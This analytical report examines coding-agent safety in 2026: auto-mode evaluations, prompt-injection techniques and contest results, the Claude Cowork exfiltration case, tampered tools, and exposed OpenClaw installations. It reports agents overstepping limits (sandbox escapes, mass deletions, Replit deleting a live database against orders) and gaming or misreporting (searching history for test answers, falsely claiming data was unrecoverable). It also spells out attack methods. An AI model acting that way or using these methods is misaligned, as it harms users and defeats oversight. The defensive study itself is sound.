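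Yan's other two groups show that a safeguard can easily lose its effect when it leaves the decision to the user. In one group, a model screened the actions first and referred ten of them to the user, including all seven that went too far. Users approved those seven 46% of the time, so the group blocked only 53.9% of them. In the other group, users wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This group blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions, and nearly nine in ten of those that went ahead did so because the user approved them when asked.

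Developers using their own machines would probably catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. But they would have to catch more than six times that share to match auto mode in Anthropic's test, and I doubt that a more realistic setting would close the gap. The test's more serious weakness is that it used *clearly* dangerous commands, which are the easiest for an automated check to recognise. A check that blocked everything would score 100%, so we also need to know how often auto mode stops harmless work. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, the false alarm rate was 0.4% on 10,000 actions from its own employees' sessions.

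### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that allow it to use their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions, there was serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database.

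These are percentages of *flagged* sessions, so comparing the two modes also depends on how often each is flagged. If the safety systems flagged 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and 3 in 1,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 63 of every million manual sessions and 72 of every million auto mode sessions, making manual approval slightly safer. The ranking reverses if auto mode sessions are flagged more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. I have no particular reason to think they are, but Anthropic's post doesn't give the flagging rates.

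Users also chose their own mode. Those who switched to auto mode before it became the default may have been more skilled, or may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which alone would make manual sessions look worse.

Another problem is that the grader is a model, and it may tend to misjudge the same actions as the model behind auto mode. If so, it will miss some of the harm that auto mode lets through. It would miss less of the harm in manual sessions, where a person made the mistake, and this would bias the comparison in favor of auto mode. It would help to have people grade a sample of sessions without knowing which mode each one used.

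### Tests of the automated check by outsiders

Auto mode does much worse when it isn't obvious what the user has authorised. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an early version in April on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, which made the user's goal clear but not the limits of the task. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond those limits. It also stopped 31.9% of the acceptable actions it reviewed.

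At the time, Anthropic itself put the miss rate at 17%. Ji and colleagues don't consider the two results contradictory, because they measured different kinds of work. Anthropic's figure also comes from only 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, about nine of which were missed, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, auto mode had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. Ambiguous requests would make this mistake more likely.

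Anthropic has since strengthened auto mode's check using results from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and the improvement also applied to attacks Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic also commissioned tests of prompt injection, with favourable results. Outsiders ran these tests, but Anthropic arranged them and published the results. The study by Ji and colleagues is more independent but describes a version that Anthropic has since changed. Somebody would need to repeat it on the current version, ideally with people judging the same ambiguous requests for comparison.

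In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that an automated check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that 11% of dangerous commands still got through in the test, and he would like more independent confirmation. In the meantime, he favours running agents where they have no access to anything that could cause serious harm.

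### The change of default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans. On 22 October, it said it would do the same in most of its other Claude apps the following week. Enterprise customers could turn auto mode on for their staff, and Anthropic promised to notify their administrators before changing their default.

Whether auto mode makes people safer depends on how they handled approvals before. People who clicked "approve" without reading almost certainly become safer. So do people with a very broad allow rule, because auto mode ignores such rules while it is on. People who read every prompt carefully may become less safe. Anthropic's earlier post called auto mode "arguably a regression" for them, and the August announcement still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

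A new default is a poor way to reach the people with the most to gain, those who had turned off all checks. Anyone who had already chosen a different default might get one message asking whether they wanted to switch, and some settings did not change. The change therefore mainly affects people who had never touched the setting, and new users are likely to be overrepresented among them. In the February study, new users were also the most likely to still be approving actions one at a time.

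Anthropic has commercial reasons to prefer fewer permission prompts. It says that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. Agents that run uninterrupted for hours also use more of the computing that Anthropic sells. Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for the extra tokens that the check uses, which removed one reason to turn it off. These commercial interests don't make the safety results wrong, but customers are being asked to accept a change that benefits Anthropic based on Anthropic's own tests.

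### Who reads the code afterwards

People who let an agent work unattended can still inspect the result before using it. Amplifying looked at 268 coding-agent pull requests merged between 30 July and 28 August 2026, all in projects that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars. A person other than the author had reviewed 44% of them. This contradicts Amplifying's headline, which says that most merged agent work still passes through a human.

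Projects reviewed nearly all pull requests from GitHub's Copilot agent but fewer than half of those from Codex and Devin. These differences are rough because the sample had only 268 pull requests, divided among several agents. Reviewed pull requests from Devin took a median of 1.8 hours to merge, compared with 20 minutes for unreviewed ones.

The 56% overstates how much code nobody read. If a programmer has Claude Code write a change, reads every line and merges it under their own name, Amplifying counts the change as unreviewed because nobody else reviewed it. Many small projects have no second reviewer. The figure should also be compared with the rate for code written by people, which is often merged without review too. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Gao and colleagues in which pull requests with an AI co-author merged faster and received fewer comments and reviews than those written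 only by people. Agents therefore seem to be associated with less review, though perhaps partly because people use them for simpler changes.

Reviewers also miss many faults. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a series of short tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. When the faulty code passed the supplied tests, the programmers found and fixed the fault in only 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

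Practice with agents didn't help participants, which counts against the idea that experienced users develop a better sense of when to step in. Programming skill did help. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners fixed 17%, although those groups had only seven and six people. The success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen the results of their earlier work. People who use agents in their jobs rarely get such prompt feedback, since a hidden flaw may not cause trouble for months.

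## How agents are hijacked and how they cause damage by mistake

An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in something it reads, and no agent maker has found a defence that always works. In one test published in 2026, no attack on Claude Code in auto mode succeeded. In another, 79.2% of attacks on Codex succeeded, but the two tests used very different attacks. Agents also delete files and overstep their instructions when no attacker is involved.

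Published cases offer four kinds of evidence, which news reports often mix up:

- A demonstration is an attack that researchers carry out on their own accounts and files.
- A flaw is a weakness in a product, whether or not anyone has exploited it.
- An attack is an attempt against real users, successful or not.
- A confirmed loss is harm that a victim or a vendor has acknowledged.

Most of the best-documented hijackings are demonstrations.

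### Why an agent obeys a stranger

Ordinary software can keep commands separate from data. If a customer types a database command into the "name" box of an order form, a well-written program stores it as a name and doesn't run it. A language model has no such separation. The harness can label one piece of text as the user's request and another as the contents of an email, but the model receives those labels as part of the same stream of text. Training makes the model likely to follow the user over instructions in the email, but doesn't guarantee it.

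Anthropic gives the example of an email that tells an agent to ignore its instructions and forward the user's last ten messages. Attackers can be much subtler. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public contest to hijack agents and sorts the attempts into 27 strategies. The most successful strategy was to write text that imitates the model's own reasoning. Other contestants forged messages from the user. One template, which presented the task as a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 of 41 scenarios and against nine models, so the weakness isn't specific to one company's product.

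Agent makers can't solve this by telling the model to ignore every instruction in a file. A programmer who asks an agent to install a library wants it to follow the library's installation guide. The agent therefore has to judge which instructions serve the user's purpose, and attackers can write harmful ones that appear to serve it. In the contest, the harmful actions always resembled the agent's assigned task. In one scenario, contestants had to make an agent that was checking for urgent email mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

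Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) says that prompt injection is impossible to prevent in the general case, but that defenders are getting much better at blocking specific attacks.

Planted instructions can also outlast the task. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns that if they get into an agent's saved memory or standing instructions, the agent loads them again every time it starts. When an agent delegates work, a helper agent may read a poisoned web page and report back to the main agent, which may trust the report more than it would have trusted the page.

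### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

An agent can leak secrets to a stranger when it has private data, reads text from outsiders and can send information out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, though an attacker may still be able to do other damage:

| What is missing | Example | What an attacker could still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
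| Private data | An agent that reads public websites and posts summaries online | Make it post falsehoods or spam |
| Untrusted text | An agent that reads only the firm's own ledgers and emails the accountant | Very little, unless somebody tampers with the ledgers |
| A way to send data out | An agent that reads payroll files and suppliers' invoices, with no network or email | Make it falsify or delete files |

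Useful agents tend to have all three. The bookkeeper's agent starts with access to private files and suppliers' invoices, and once it can write to a supplier, it can also send private data out.

It can also be hard to tell whether an agent is able to send data to an attacker. In 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that a hijacked Claude Code could leak access keys through DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses. The agent could hide a key in an address and look it up, which sent the key to the attacker. Anthropic fixed the flaw in early June that year, according to *Claude Code*, a post on Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red.

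Microsoft's office agent had a comparable weakness. PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes a malicious skill that fetched commands from an attacker's server and sent back whatever the agent could reach, including Outlook mail, SharePoint files and chat history. PromptArmor sells AI security services and benefits from publicity for such findings, but its account of a similar flaw in Claude Cowork matches what Anthropic later published.

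### The Claude Cowork case

Anthropic had known about the weakness for eleven weeks when it released Cowork:

- **25 October 2025:** Rehberger reported it to Anthropic, which closed the report within an hour as out of scope.
- **30 October 2025:** Anthropic told him that the report was in scope after all and blamed a mistake in its process.
- **12 January 2026:** Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview for subscribers paying at least $100 a month.
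- **14 January 2026:** PromptArmor published a demonstration of file theft from Cowork.
- **16 January 2026:** The press reported that Anthropic planned to change Cowork. The same day, Cowork became available on the $20 plan.
- **By 30 May 2026:** Anthropic had described the completed fix.

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a demonstration in which a user connected a folder of confidential property documents to Cowork, then gave it a file from the internet that looked like a skill for analysing them. Without asking the user for approval, the agent followed instructions hidden in the file and uploaded a loan estimate, which included parts of Social Security numbers, to the attacker's account.

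Cowork had a defence against this kind of theft. The code it ran could contact only a short list of approved internet addresses. Anthropic's own servers were on the list because Cowork can't work without them, and those servers also accept file uploads from any Anthropic customer. The planted instructions supplied the attacker's access key, so the upload went to an approved address but into the attacker's account.

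PromptArmor ran its main demonstration on Haiku, a small Claude model. In a second test, Opus 4.5, a stronger model, leaked customer records through the same route. PromptArmor reported no victims.

Accounts disagree about where the weakness first appeared. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* and Apostol's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (2026) place it in Claude Code. PromptArmor and The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* place it in ordinary Claude chat.

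Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Rehberger's original report, shows that the attack targeted the Claude chatbot rather than Claude Code. It describes an attack on Code Interpreter, the feature that lets the chatbot run small programs, and its demonstration stole a user's previous conversation. The similar names probably caused the mix-up. SecurityWeek, for example, wrote of "Claude Code Interpreter's sandbox", which readers could easily mistake for Claude Code. Rehberger's separate DNS finding, which did concern Claude Code, probably added to the confusion.

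The Decoder notes that Anthropic built Cowork in about a week and a half and questions whether security got enough attention. But the weakness existed before Cowork, so more time would have helped only if Anthropic had used it to deal with Rehberger's report.

Anthropic eventually fixed this with a small program inside Cowork's virtual machine that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's servers and rejects any request without that session's own credentials. In October, Rehberger had similarly recommended that Claude be able to communicate only with the logged-in user's account. InfoQ (2026) concludes that approving an address gives an agent access to every function available at that address.

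In its post, Anthropic credits the discovery to an unnamed third party and doesn't date the fix. On 30 May, Willison (2026) connected the post to the January case. After the fix, researchers at Armadin showed how to break through parts of the Windows version of the sandbox. Their attack requires that the attacker can already run programs on the computer, and Anthropic doesn't consider that a security issue (SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026)).

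### Asking users to watch for trouble

When Anthropic released Cowork, it advised users to keep sensitive files away from it and to monitor it for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". Willison objected on launch day, two days before the demonstration, that it isn't fair to ask this of people who don't program, and he repeats the argument in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (2026). He credits Anthropic with warning users honestly and running Cowork in a sandbox by default, but argues that filters can't guarantee protection and that ordinary users can't be expected to protect themselves from the attacks that get through.

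The PromptArmor demonstration supports him. A user could have noticed the theft only by expanding a collapsed panel, reading the command inside it, and realising that an upload to Anthropic's own servers used somebody else's key. An attacker can also tell the agent not to mention the attack. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, an attack generally counted as successful only if the agent's final answer gave no sign of it, and contestants still succeeded 8,648 times.

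Technical knowledge doesn't always protect users. In February 2026, Anthropic ran an internal exercise in which a researcher emailed an employee instructions to paste into Claude Code. The employee ran them. They looked like routine set-up, but one step sent the employee's cloud access keys to an outside address. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the keys 24 times. Because the instructions came from the user, the model and its filters had little basis for flagging them. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have reliably prevented the theft.

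In the same post, Anthropic says that office workers shouldn't be expected to judge technical commands and need a fixed boundary, which is close to Willison's view. Anyone can follow the other half of its launch advice, to keep sensitive files out of reach, but PromptArmor points out that Anthropic was also encouraging people to let Cowork organise their desktops.

### The Trajectory Labs test

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested how well Claude Code and Codex resist prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned the test and published the results in its August announcement about auto mode. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, kept them from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. In real use, a successful attack would have caused serious harm, such as fraud or theft of sensitive data.

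| Agent and setting | Share of attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Code in auto mode, with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0% |
| Claude Code with no permission checks, average of Anthropic's latest models | 0.09% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, in its Auto-review mode | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, in its Full Access mode | 19.03% |

Anthropic presents these figures as evidence for auto mode, but they are stronger evidence of the models' own resistance to attack. Attacks on Claude already failed more than 99.9% of the time without any checks, so auto mode had very few successful attacks left to prevent. OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, had far more to prevent and cut successful attacks by about 70%.

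A result of zero also doesn't mean the true rate is zero. If all 720 attempts on a model were independent, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.4%. But ten runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike. If the test is effectively 72 independent trials, the true rate could be as high as about 4%.

The choice of attacks matters even more. Trajectory Labs refined its attacks against Opus 4.7, an older Claude model, and then used them unchanged on every model in the test. This could have put the newer Claude models at a disadvantage, because they may share weaknesses with the older one. But it could also have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, because Anthropic had had time to train its newer models to avoid the older one's mistakes. Attacks developed against one company's model can also work on others. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks which had beaten Opus 4.5, the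 most resistant model in their contest, worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. A fairer comparison would use attacks developed separately for each product.

Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both agents, so the test left out the protections in the companies' Chrome extensions. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic acknowledges that the new version could change the results.

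### Attackers who adapt

Real attackers can look at a failed attempt and try something else. Participants in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed could do the same, because they saw how the agent responded each time. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models.

Every model was vulnerable to some attacks. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded least often in coding tasks, at 2.5%, compared with 3.1% for agents that operated a screen and 4.8% for agents that used other tools. Successes kept accumulating at a fairly steady rate, so contestants weren't running out of attacks that worked. Even against Opus 4.5, at least one attack succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios.

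The contest was more independent than the Trajectory Labs test, but not fully independent. Gray Swan AI, a security company, organised it with sponsorship from the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI companies, and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper. The models also date from 2025, and most ran with extended reasoning switched off.

These percentages don't measure how often agents get hijacked in daily use. The researchers treat them as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn, because contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages a stranger usually lacks. Even a low success rate can be worthwhile for an attacker, because sending a file costs almost nothing. If someone emailed a poisoned invoice to 10,000 firms whose agents read it, and 0.1% of the attempts worked, agents at ten firms would be hijacked.

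Attacks are also more likely to succeed when attackers can try repeatedly. Anthropic reports that in a Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on the first try, but 5% to 6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 tries. Figures relayed by Schneier on Security show progress since then and large differences between vendors. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases and against GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0%. OpenAI's model also did much worse in Trajectory Labs' separate test, so the ranking is more believable than the exact gap.

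Researchers at Concordia University in Canada found far higher success rates with a benchmark built around issues, the bug reports and requests that people post to a software project. An agent asked to fix an issue may read the description, the comments and any linked documents before changing the code. Daniel Vaughan's *IssueTrojanBench* (2026) reports that the researchers made 696 malicious versions of six issues from two real projects, and that 66.5% of these versions got past every safeguard in Codex, Cursor and Claude Code. Codex did worst, letting through 79.2%. None of the refusals came from the protections that the agent software adds around the model.

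This result doesn't necessarily contradict Trajectory Labs' zero. In most prompt injection tests, the planted text tells the agent to do something the user never asked for. Here, the user has told the agent to act on the issue, so the agent is supposed to follow a stranger's text and has to notice that one part of it is malicious. The 696 versions also come from only six originals, so the percentage could change a lot with different ones. Still, fixing issues is one of the most common uses of coding agents, and anyone with an account can usually post an issue to a public project.

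Auto mode doesn't stop all of these attacks, according to the AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief*. The institute, a research group that studies the AI industry, built an attack on agents that check other people's code for security problems. The brief says that instructions scattered through a library's source code could make the agent run the attacker's program, with Claude Code in auto mode or Codex in Auto-review and no unusual settings. The affected models include Sonnet 5, which had withstood every attack in Trajectory Labs' test. One demonstration shows that the attack can succeed, but not how often.

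### Tampered coding tools

Attackers can also tamper with the software around an agent. In July 2025, an outsider got a malicious change into the public code for Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, and Amazon shipped it in an official release of the assistant's extension for Microsoft's VS Code editor. The change contained plain-language instructions for the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon said no customers' resources had been affected.

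The following month, attackers published poisoned versions of Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript projects. The malicious code stole passwords and access keys from programmers who installed it and posted them publicly on GitHub. It also looked for coding agents on the victim's machine, including Claude Code, and tried to run them with their permission checks switched off to search for valuable files.

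The Nx attack caused confirmed losses, but it wasn't prompt injection in the usual sense, because the attackers were already running their own program on the victim's computer. They would have stolen many of the same keys without an agent. The agent helped them because it could search a disk more flexibly than a fixed script, using permissions the victim had already given it.

Just opening a project can trigger a flaw of this kind. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three vulnerabilities in Claude Code that took effect before it asked whether the user trusted the folder. In the simplest, a project's settings file could contain a command that ran as soon as Claude Code started. A programmer who downloaded the project only to review someone's changes would have run the attacker's command without agreeing to anything. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait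 for the user's answer before it processes those settings.

Checking a tool before installing it doesn't fully solve the problem. Anthropic points out that a connector can pass a malware scan and still bring in a poisoned document from the service it connects to. The operator of an online tool can also change its behavior after the user has approved it. Skills carry the same risk, and attackers have published malicious ones for OpenClaw.

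### Attacks on real users

Attackers have begun to target coding agents with planted instructions. The security company Zscaler documented two active campaigns on 2 July 2026, according to *Prompt Injection Is Architectural. Your Model Can't Save You* (2026), a post by another vendor, Hyrax. Zscaler also tested 26 models, and four of them made payments to an attacker's account after reading hidden instructions on malicious websites. Because these payments happened in a test, they aren't evidence that anyone lost money.

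Confirmed losses from prompt injection are few compared with the number of demonstrations. One possible reason is that attackers still find it easier to use older methods, such as stealing passwords with fake login pages. Another is that newer models refuse most attacks.

A lack of reported victims is weak evidence that there are none, because victims may never find out. Anthropic notes that when planted text makes an agent send data away, the log shows only a successful action that the agent had permission to take. Companies also have difficulty detecting theft through Cowork on their employees' computers, because the virtual machine that contains the agent keeps out the security software that would normally watch for it. Administrators can collect records afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

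### Damage without an attacker

Agents also cause harm while trying to do what the user asked. They may misread the request, choose a drastic solution, or bypass an obstacle that was there for a reason. Anthropic says its more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Some of its models have broken out of a sandbox to finish a task, and one searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test.

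Two near misses at Anthropic show how large such mistakes can get. During a long session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs. It had also prepared deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. In the other case, an employee asked for read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Auto mode blocked both actions. Anthropic selected these examples to promote auto mode, so they don't indicate how often such mistakes happen.

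In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it not to make changes. Replit's chief executive publicly acknowledged the failure. Lemkin recovered the data, although the agent had told him this was impossible. An agent's explanation of its own mistake can therefore also be wrong, and a user who believed this one might have given up on recoverable work.

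Neither the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* nor Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions shows how often agents make such mistakes. The payroll company Gusto reports that, in ordinary work, auto mode has blocked at least one action in about 10% of the company's sessions since mid-May 2026. This suggests that agents regularly attempt actions a cautious reviewer would want to look at. It isn't an accident rate, because some of the blocked actions would have been harmless and the check will have missed some dangerous ones.

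Filters for planted instructions don't prevent these mistakes, because there are none to find. Limiting an agent's access helps against both hijacking and mistakes. An agent that can read a database but not write to it can't delete records, whether a stranger tells it to or it misunderstands its owner. Backups also help with deletions if the agent can't delete them, but they can't undo a leak.

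## OpenClaw: fast uptake and exposed installations in one product

OpenClaw is a free, open-source, self-hosted assistant that takes its owner's instructions through a messaging app. At the end of January 2026, it gained more than 85,000 GitHub stars in about a week. Within days, researchers had reported a serious flaw, more than 20,000 exposed instances and 341 malicious skills. OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw before it became public, but ten days later, 78% of the exposed instances in one scan still had a product name from before the fix.

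Nobody knows how many people use OpenClaw. Counts of its exposed instances range from about 21,000 to more than 600,000, in large part because the sources counted different things.

### What OpenClaw does and what it can reach

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025 as Warelay. By January he had renamed it Clawdbot, a pun on Claude. He changed the name to Moltbot on 27 January after Anthropic made a trademark complaint. Three days later he changed it to OpenClaw because he didn't much like the name Moltbot.

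OpenClaw is a harness with no language model of its own, so the owner connects it to one such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek. It can then browse the web, shop, read and write files, send email, take screenshots and operate desktop applications, according to Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026). It also keeps a memory of conversations from weeks or months earlier. BestHub's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* cites Steinberger as saying that users can choose whether to give it full access to the machine or run it in a sandbox.

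To do these jobs, OpenClaw needs a password or access key for every service the owner connects, and it often stores them unencrypted on the machine. Anyone who takes over an installation can therefore get into the owner's mail, chat and cloud accounts. One of the maintainers, known as Shadow, warned in January that if you can't use a command line, it is "far too dangerous of a project for you to use safely".

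### The record from November 2025

| Date | Uptake and project | Security |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 November 2025 | First release, as Warelay | |
| 25–26 January 2026 | | Hundreds of exposed control pages found; stricter password rule added |
| 27–30 January | Two changes of name; over 85,000 stars | First fake skills; fix for the main flaw |
| 31 January | | 21,639 exposed instances |
| 1 February | 2,857 skills in the marketplace | Main flaw made public; 341 malicious skills |
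| 9 February | | 28,663 addresses with exposed instances |
| 14 February | Steinberger's move to OpenAI announced, with a foundation to run the project | |
| 16 February | Over 10,700 skills | 824 malicious skills |
| 2 March | 247,000 stars | |
| 18–21 March | | Nine new flaws logged in four days |
| 31 March | | 63,070 exposed instances |
| 30 April | About 346,000 stars | |
| 31 May | 67,453 skills | 206 rated malicious by the marketplace |
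| 30 August | Version 2.0 | Sandbox still off by default |

The January star count comes from Palo Alto Networks. The April count comes from *OpenClaw's Security Crisis* (2026) by ClawSpiral, a fan site and therefore a weak source. On these figures, stars nearly tripled between late January and 2 March, then rose by about 40% over the next two months.

Stars don't measure use, and there is no reliable count of installations or active users. According to *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), which checks one security company's findings against the program's code, OpenClaw doesn't report usage to its makers, so even they can't count its users. On 1 February, depthfirst wrote in *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) that over 100,000 developers trusted the program. That figure is close to the number of stars at the time and may simply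 be the star count.

Moltbook, a social network for agents that many OpenClaw owners joined, had about 770,000 registered agents by early February. That figure is also a poor count of people. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2026) that the agents' conversations were "mostly performative" and partly faked.

### How a scan finds an installation

Programs that accept connections over the internet listen on numbered ports at a machine's numerical address. A scanner can look for a particular program by trying one port at every address and recording which addresses respond as that program would. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) used this method for a year to find installations of Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer. After each daily scan, it requested each installation's list of models and, from February 2025, its software version.

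That study found 152,137 addresses over the whole year. A running total like this can be far larger than the number on any single day, because owners switch machines off and hosting companies assign new addresses.

Censys, a company that continually scans the internet, searched for the title of OpenClaw's control page, where owners manage the agent. Its report, *OpenClaw in the Wild*, lists 21,639 instances on 31 January, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. The search covered the titles "Moltbot Control" and "clawdbot Control" but not the day-old name OpenClaw, so the count was probably a little low.

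Most of the instances Censys found still required an access token, so strangers who could reach a control page couldn't necessarily use it. Some control pages did let strangers in. MITRE (2026), an American research organisation, describes a researcher who found hundreds of exposed control pages, obtained credentials for connected applications and gave commands through the chat page.

Sources disagree about why so many installations were exposed. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) reports that OpenClaw accepted connections from any network unless the owner restricted it, but Censys found that it listened only on the owner's machine by default. According to *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)*, both can be right, because the ordinary installation accepts only local connections, while a packaged version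 for Docker, a tool that runs programs in containers, accepts connections from the network. Older versions may have been more permissive, according to the same analysis.

Modat, another scanning company, found that only 88 of 1,487 machines announcing an OpenClaw service were publicly accessible on 28 January. Those machines may not be typical, but the result shows that an installation can be running without being exposed.

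### Why the totals differ

Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* gives a count covering nearly two weeks by Bitsight, a security-rating company. Its rival SecurityScorecard published a report on 9 February and a dashboard that it updates every 15 minutes. Because SecurityScorecard's totals kept changing, Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* and HEAL Security's *15,200 OpenClaw Control Panels with Full System Access Exposed to the Internet* give different numbers from the same research. Penligent, a security vendor, collects the larger claims that followed. At the end of March, CyberDesserts ran a new search of the Censys data for *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026).

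| Source | Period | Total | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 | Control pages with either of two older titles |
| Cruz | 27 January to 8 February | over 30,000 | Instances observed during the whole period |
| SiliconANGLE | 9 February | 28,663 | Addresses, in 76 countries |
| Infosecurity Magazine | about 9 February | 40,214 | Instances on those addresses |
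| HEAL Security | about 9 February | 42,900 | Addresses, after an update |
| Penligent | February | over 135,000 | Instances on the dashboard, as reported by The Register |
| CyberDesserts | 31 March | 63,070 | Instances that answered a recent scan |

The first three totals agree fairly well, considering how fast OpenClaw was spreading. The 40,214 figure is higher partly because it counts some addresses more than once, averaging 1.4 instances per address. One machine can run several copies, and this scan also searched domain names, so it may have counted the same copy under two of them.

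The 135,000 figure is much harder to accept as a count of new installations, because it appeared at most a few days after the 40,214 figure. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* quotes the company's vice-president Jeremy Turner attributing the growth to new users. But the company also says it found more than 40,000 instances in its first 24 hours of scanning. A scan that has just started will keep finding installations that already existed.

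The method probably also changed. Instances linked to earlier security breaches rose almost a hundredfold over roughly the same period, from 549 to about 53,300, while the total rose little more than threefold. Rao, in *42,900 OpenClaw Exposed Control Panels and Why You Should Care*, describes the 53,300 as part of the 42,900, which is impossible. He also says they are 33.8% of the total, which would make the total nearly 158,000, so he has evidently combined two versions of the dashboard.

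Decoys inflate the totals by an unknown amount. Researchers set up fake or deliberately vulnerable installations to study attackers, and a scanner can mistake a good decoy for a real installation. In one experiment described by BestHub, attackers broke into an exposed instance within minutes. There were probably few decoys in January, when hardly anyone had heard of OpenClaw, and more after it became well known.

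Still larger numbers come from a public "watchboard". *250,000 AI Agent Instances Exposed on the Internet* (2026) reported its total in March, when the Censys data showed 63,070. *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard* (fanweixiao) later showed a total of 605,904. The site promotes a paid service for running agents securely, and nobody seems to have verified its list. The totals could be this high because the site never removes dead addresses from its count.

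Academic papers have repeated some of this confusion. *ASTELD* (2026), an August paper, reports more than 500,000 internet-facing instances, of which over 15,000 (about 3%) were directly exploitable. The 15,000 appears to come from February, when 15,200 of 42,900 instances were exploitable. If so, the exploitable share was about 35% at the time, and nobody has measured it for the larger total.

### The 45% and the 63%

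In its February report, SecurityScorecard flagged 12,812 instances as open to remote takeover, meaning that an attacker could run commands on the machine. That is 32% of the 40,214 instances. Dividing by the 28,663 addresses gives about 45%, but this is a worse comparison because one address can hold several instances. The updated figures, 15,200 of 42,900, give 35.4%, the share the company uses on its website.

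The same research also produced a figure of 63%, which SiliconANGLE describes as the share of deployments "classified as exploitable" and Infosecurity Magazine as the share that are "vulnerable". It can't be the share of all instances open to remote takeover, because 63% of 40,214 is about 25,300, not 12,812. It doesn't match the number with known vulnerabilities either, which Infosecurity Magazine puts at 1,493. The 12,812 may be 63% of a smaller group of about 20,300 instances, perhaps those the scan could assess, but this is a guess. The reports show only that the 63% reflects the company's own broad classification of risk.

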